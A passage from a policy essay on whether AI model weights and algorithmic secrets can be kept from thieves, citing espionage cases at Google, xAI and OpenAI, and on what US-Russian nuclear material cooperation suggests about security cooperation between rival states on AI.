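#### Ten kilobytes a month

The *AI 2027* scenario goes furthest in treating secrets as perishable. Dean counts only the information a company produced in the past month, ranks it by usefulness, and takes the top 10 kilobytes, or roughly 1,700 words. A company is secure against a class of attacker if there is a 95 percent chance that an attempt by that class would steal no more than 1 of those 10 kilobytes.

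Dean compares a one-kilobyte secret, about the length of a long paragraph, with the 2 terabytes a thief would need to take for a model's weights. He describes the difference as around a millionfold, but his figures give two billion. Either way, a limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of weights for months would not protect a secret that small.

The definition ignores everything more than a month old. A one-month cutoff suits Dean's scenario, in which AI soon speeds up research many times over, but it is too short for the pace of research so far. DeepSeek took 130 days to follow o1-preview, so OpenAI's method would still have been well worth stealing in its second or third month. The definition also treats every part of the 10 kilobytes alike, though one sentence might contain most of the value.

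Dean estimates that in 2025 about 1,000 people at a leading American company had fairly broad access to its insights. He assumes that about 0.5 percent of them were leaking to the other side, based on the number of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If each person has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy depends heavily on how many people know the secret.

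| People who know the secret | Chance that at least one is a spy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 30 | 14% |

These figures help explain why people disagree about whether companies can keep their algorithms secret. Brundage has in mind a company where ideas circulate freely, which makes a leak almost certain. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He compares AI companies with trading firms, which keep their advantage for years even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation.

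If a company divided 1,000 staff into separate groups of about 30, it would still have around five spies, but each would know only one group's secrets. About one group in seven would leak, which is much better than losing everything if researchers can still do good work without talking to the other groups.

### What thieves have taken so far

#### Google's chips

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken confidential files while pursuing AI ventures in China. Aschenbrenner calls the material "key AI code", while Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes more than 500 documents about chip design. The charges covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

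Most of this falls outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, which excludes hardware. But it is attractive for the same reason insights are, because someone with a working design for an AI supercomputer can train many models on it. Hardware designs also tend to stay useful longer than models, because new chips take years to develop.

Ding worked on the software for Google's AI data centres, so he probably took these files because he could reach them and his new ventures needed them. The speed at which weights lose value was probably not his reason, since he began taking the files in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and long before an open-weight model had matched GPT-4.

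#### xAI's departing staff

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models. xAI claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering work. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain its source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because the complaint contained too little about misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to submit a new version.

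xAI gave away the weights of an old model, Grok 2.5, in the same month that it sued Li. This suggests xAI expected its methods to stay valuable after the model had lost most of its value.

The suits are weaker evidence of what the material was worth. A company suing a competitor has a strong reason to exaggerate, and "years of engineering" is hard to reconcile with how quickly developers have been catching up with one another. The suits also show how difficult it is to separate theft from hiring. OpenAI could lawfully want an experienced engineer for his skills, whether or not he brought any files.

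#### The recorder at OpenAI

If officials are right about the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI in October 2026, the target was know-how, because recording conversations can't capture terabytes of weights. Executives' conversations could also reveal plans, release dates and deals, which lose value even faster than models do. It isn't publicly known who would have received the recordings, so the case is little help in judging whether a foreign state or a competitor now prefers secrets to weights.

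#### Obsolescence or convenience?

Know-how is easier to steal than weights, which could explain all these cases more simply than a shift away from weights. It is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, so many employees can take some of it. Far fewer can take a frontier model's weights, and the file is enormous. Know-how would be easier to steal even if weights kept their value for as long as plutonium does.

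Court cases also overrepresent theft by former employees. Employers know where these people went and often which files they opened, so they can sue or call the police. A foreign intelligence agency that copied a model remotely would be unlikely to appear in court.

Better evidence of a shift would be a thief who could have taken a current model's weights but took only research notes, and no such case is public. If obsolescence does change any thief's choice, that thief is most likely a state or a large company that already has chips and engineers and is only a few months behind. Stealing an ordinary frontier model would give it a one-time gain of those few months. Stealing a secret that halved its need for computing power could keep it five to eight months ahead of where it would otherwise be, until others made the same discovery.

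A state that had broken into a developer's network could steal both the weights and the algorithmic secrets. The most useful secrets would add a few kilobytes to a theft of several terabytes, and the stolen model could help the state's engineers use them.

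## What does the difference mean for security cooperation between rival states?

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) last so long that rival states had good reason to help each other get rid of them. Once Russia had diluted a kilogram of HEU from weapons, neither Russia nor the United States had to worry about that kilogram again. Model weights leave no lasting stock to remove, so rival states would have to cooperate through practices that both sides maintain for every new model.

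### Guarding the Soviet stocks

The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia with an enormous amount of nuclear weapons material and little money to guard it. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a 2013 estimate that Russia still held at least 617 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 120 tonnes of plutonium. The plutonium alone amounts to 15,000 of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of 8 kg each.

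Over two decades, the US Department of Energy spent more than $1 billion on security at dozens of Russian sites. The money paid for fences, metal doors, cameras, computerised inventories and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Three specialists from Russia's Kurchatov Institute, Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin, say the programme succeeded because both countries urgently needed it.

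From the start, secrecy limited US work to secure Russia's nuclear material. In 2001 GAO reported that the Department of Energy was improving security for 192 tonnes of material, but that Russian worries about state secrets were holding up work on several hundred tonnes more. In 2007 GAO questioned the department's claim to have "secured" 175 buildings, because the department counted buildings that had received only limited improvements.

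In December 2014, after the invasion of Ukraine and the American sanctions that followed, Russia ended nearly all of this cooperation. By then some of the cameras and monitoring equipment from the early years were out of date. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. American specialists can no longer visit, so they don't know what condition the equipment is in. The independent experts GAO interviewed thought Russian sites were probably still guarded against outsiders, but not well enough against theft by their own staff.

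Security improvements were temporary even for plutonium. A camera lasts perhaps ten years and a guard's training less, so only destroying the material removes the danger permanently.

### Uranium that became electricity

In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013), Russian plants cut the weapon parts into shavings, burned the shavings to an oxide, turned the oxide into a gas and mixed it with uranium of very low enrichment. This reduced the share of uranium-235 from about 90 percent to 5 percent or less.

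The result was 15,259 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that the uranium generated nearly 10 percent of American electricity for much of the two decades. It also reports that the last shipment left St Petersburg on 14 November 2013.

Each country let the other's monitors into its plants. American monitors took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year with portable detectors to check that the uranium arriving in sealed containers was weapons-grade. Russian monitors visited American enrichment and fuel plants to confirm that the diluted uranium became fuel.

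Russia earned $17 billion from the deal, according to *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013). That is about $34,000 per kilogram of HEU, roughly a thousandth of what the smugglers in Moldova were asking. Russia could accept the lower price because it had far more HEU than it needed and a lawful customer for all of it. Besides safety, Russia got money and the United States got fuel, which probably helped the deal last 20 years.

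Relations broke down the year after the last shipment, but Russia cannot make warheads from uranium that American reactors have already used.

### Plutonium still in storage

Plans to dispose of surplus plutonium went much worse. In 2000 the two countries each promised to eliminate 34 tonnes. US officials estimated that the combined amount was enough for around 17,000 weapons, according to Seed Daily. Twenty years later neither country had begun, according to *Global Stocks of Separated Plutonium* (von Hippel and Takubo, 2020).

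The original plan was to turn most of the plutonium into reactor fuel, but the factories became too expensive. In 2016 the Obama administration decided, without Russia's consent, to dilute the American share and bury it. Russia had long objected to burial because the United States could dig the plutonium up and reuse it in warheads. It wanted both sides to irradiate their plutonium in reactors, which changes the mix of isotopes. The Americans worried more about theft by terrorists or other groups than about reuse, since Russia still had about 90 tonnes left for weapons.

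Russia suspended its participation in the agreement in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) notes that the agreement had never entered into force, because Russia never officially published the law ratifying it. A 2016 presidential decree forbidding any military use of the 34 tonnes of plutonium appears to remain valid.

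The United States has also changed its plan again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to most of the dilution. The Department of Energy (2026) is now negotiating with five companies that want to use nearly 20 tonnes of the plutonium in reactor fuel or research. Experts interviewed for *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) said the plan is risky.

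Plutonium's durability probably made these delays easier, because a government that postpones disposal for a year has the same problem the next year, and no deadline forces it to act. In the 25 years after the two countries signed, decay removed only about 24 kilograms from each 34-tonne stock. The National Research Council's *Plutonium-239* (2003) describes an American standard for storage of up to 50 years, so the cans will wear out before the plutonium decays.

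New production can also offset disposal. Von Hippel and Takubo found that the world's stock of separated civilian plutonium, which can be used in weapons, had doubled in about two decades.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is useful throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes too fast for institutions to keep up. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry and warnings from failed policies, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

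Hatz's list of differences does not include how long a stolen asset keeps its value. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes a related point, describing the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference from nuclear technology, but it doesn't discuss how that speed affects cooperation between rivals.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case against the nuclear model. It argues that nuclear controls work because a few states control essential materials, and that AI has no equivalent. Smugglers get advanced chips past export controls, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. It also argues that even the oldest nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article recommends standards bodies like the one for civil aviation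 instead.

The evidence on open-weight models mostly supports this argument. A treaty protecting GPT-5's weights could have kept its abilities exclusive for at most about eight months, because other developers built equivalents without stealing anything. But AI Frontiers acknowledges that export controls can delay the spread of AI, and securing weights does the same. Two rival states might still want an eight-month delay if defenders used it to repair software. The argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban on spreading AI than against joint efforts to slow theft.

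Model weights are harder to inspect than plutonium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that nuclear facilities and material flows give inspectors physical things to check. An inspector can weigh plutonium before and after a visit, but cannot count the copies of a file. Hatz reports that Baker thinks inspectors could manage if they focused on chips, while Sastry and colleagues warn that controlling hardware may no longer help once someone releases a trained model. Chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to a lasting stock, since they are physical and work for years, but an agreement to count them would limit who can train and run models, not who can steal them.

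### Why rivals might hold back

Scholars have published very little on whether the short-lived value of stolen weights helps or hinders cooperation, so the arguments on both sides are largely inferred from the nuclear cases.

Rival states compete for the AI capabilities that stolen weights would provide. If joint security work taught Chinese developers enough to save them three months, the American lead would be gone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists advancing a rival's capabilities among the risks of joint safety research, along with exposing secrets and letting a partner plant a hidden weakness in shared systems. By contrast, American engineers in the 1990s could advise Russia on fences without weakening their own country's nuclear position.

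The likely thieves of weights and plutonium also differ. Brundage notes that countries with better nuclear security help others because almost nobody benefits from loose weapons. The United States was afraid that terrorists or a hostile government would steal Russian plutonium, and had no need to steal any itself. But the rival state is one of the most capable thieves of model weights. If American experts helped a Chinese company guard an unreleased model, they might be locking out American spies. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their best weights, so they have less to guard.

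Rival governments still have a common interest, because neither wants a criminal group to have a powerful hacking model without safeguards. But most measures that would stop a criminal group are ordinary good practice, which a company can adopt without its rival's help. The rival's help would be most useful for the harder defences, which are the ones each state would least like the other to have.

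The gains from any cooperation would also be brief. If Russia and the United States had stopped the uranium deal halfway, 250 tonnes of uranium would still have been gone. If two states stopped cooperating on weights, their earlier work would be worth little within a year or so. However, they wouldn't leave behind hundreds of tonnes of dangerous material monitored by ageing cameras.

### Why it might be easier

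Trusting a rival is less risky when stolen model weights lose their value quickly. If the rival cheats over one model, a state loses only months of advantage, and it can decide whether to keep cooperating before the next model arrives.

Suppose two states promise not to steal each other's models, and each new model is a new round. Keeping the promise is worth b to each state per round. Cheating is worth an extra g per round, until the victim finds out after k rounds and ends the agreement. If an agreement that both sides honour has a chance s of lasting from one round to the next, keeping the promise pays as long as

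g < b × s^k / (1 − s^k).

If s is 90 percent and cheating is discovered after one round, a state should keep its promise unless stealing is worth more than nine times b. If the theft stays hidden for three rounds, the limit falls to about 2.7 times b. A three-round delay is realistic because three rounds take about ten months at the leading developers' pace, roughly the average life of the hidden attacks that Axelrod and Iliev mention.

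Frequent rounds help only if each side can detect cheating quickly, as the monitors in the uranium plants could. The promise is also weakest when a single model matters most, because if a stolen model could speed up AI research many times over, g might be larger than anything the agreement could offer.

A second possible advantage is that states could share details of superseded systems at little risk. A company might tell a foreign counterpart how somebody tried to steal a retired model, or how it discovered the attempt. This is less safe than it seems, because a developer replaces its models every few months but keeps the same data centre and many of the same defences. A description of how it guarded last year's model may therefore help a spy steal this year's. Weights are usually superseded before the equipment guarding them is replaced, whereas plutonium outlasts its security equipment.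 It would be safer to share a general lesson about a defence that both sides have since replaced.

A government is also less likely to need a drastic response to a theft of weights. AI Frontiers cites the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that even a primitive bomb would matter a great deal. A government may attack to stop a rival from building a weapon that it expects to last for decades, but if an ordinary model is stolen, a free equivalent may already be available or may be soon. The government still has to remove the intruder, but it gains little by bombing a data centre, especially as the thief may have copies elsewhere.

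How the difference affects cooperation depends on whether governments believe that the advantage from stolen weights will fade. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure needed for it. Such a threat makes sense if the first state to build a superhuman AI might stay ahead permanently. A state that believed this would treat the theft of a key model as an emergency, and might feel it had only weeks to act before the thief built something better.

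### Agreements that outlast a model

Nuclear agreements can run for decades, far longer than an AI model stays at the frontier. The US-Russian uranium deal ran for 20 years, and the two countries' plutonium agreement failed over the course of 25. An AI agreement that named particular models would be out of date before most legislatures could ratify it.

Klyman and Piliero suggest rules about behaviour. They cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrains dangerous manoeuvres whatever ships the two navies have, and requires each side to warn the other of some manoeuvres in advance. For AI, states could warn each other of dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. These rules would apply unchanged to next year's models. However, announcing a training run would reveal something about a company's plans, which would be useful to a rival only three months behind.

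Klyman and Piliero note that in 2015 the American and Chinese presidents promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking. That promise would seem to cover model weights, but it offers little protection because nobody can check whether it is being kept. American security professionals still expect a state to steal model weights.

Governments can share some safety technology without giving much away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that these early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that features of the technology determine whether such help is feasible. As Hatz summarises the argument, complex systems require closer contact and more trust, because each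 side risks exposing sensitive information. Modern defences for model weights are complex, and they run on the same machines as the secrets they protect.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. Bucknall and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about technical work, and consider shared protocols and verification methods the most suitable areas. Verification that could detect theft would address the main weakness of a promise not to steal, but at present verification looks more promising for checking chips and training runs.

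RAND adds that the exchange over nuclear locks depended partly on earlier contact between experts. The United States and China have little official contact of this kind, even on nuclear security. NTI (2026), an American nuclear-risk non-profit, reports that strategic competition has derailed the official talks, though experts from both countries met in July at a centre near Beijing that their governments opened jointly ten years earlier.
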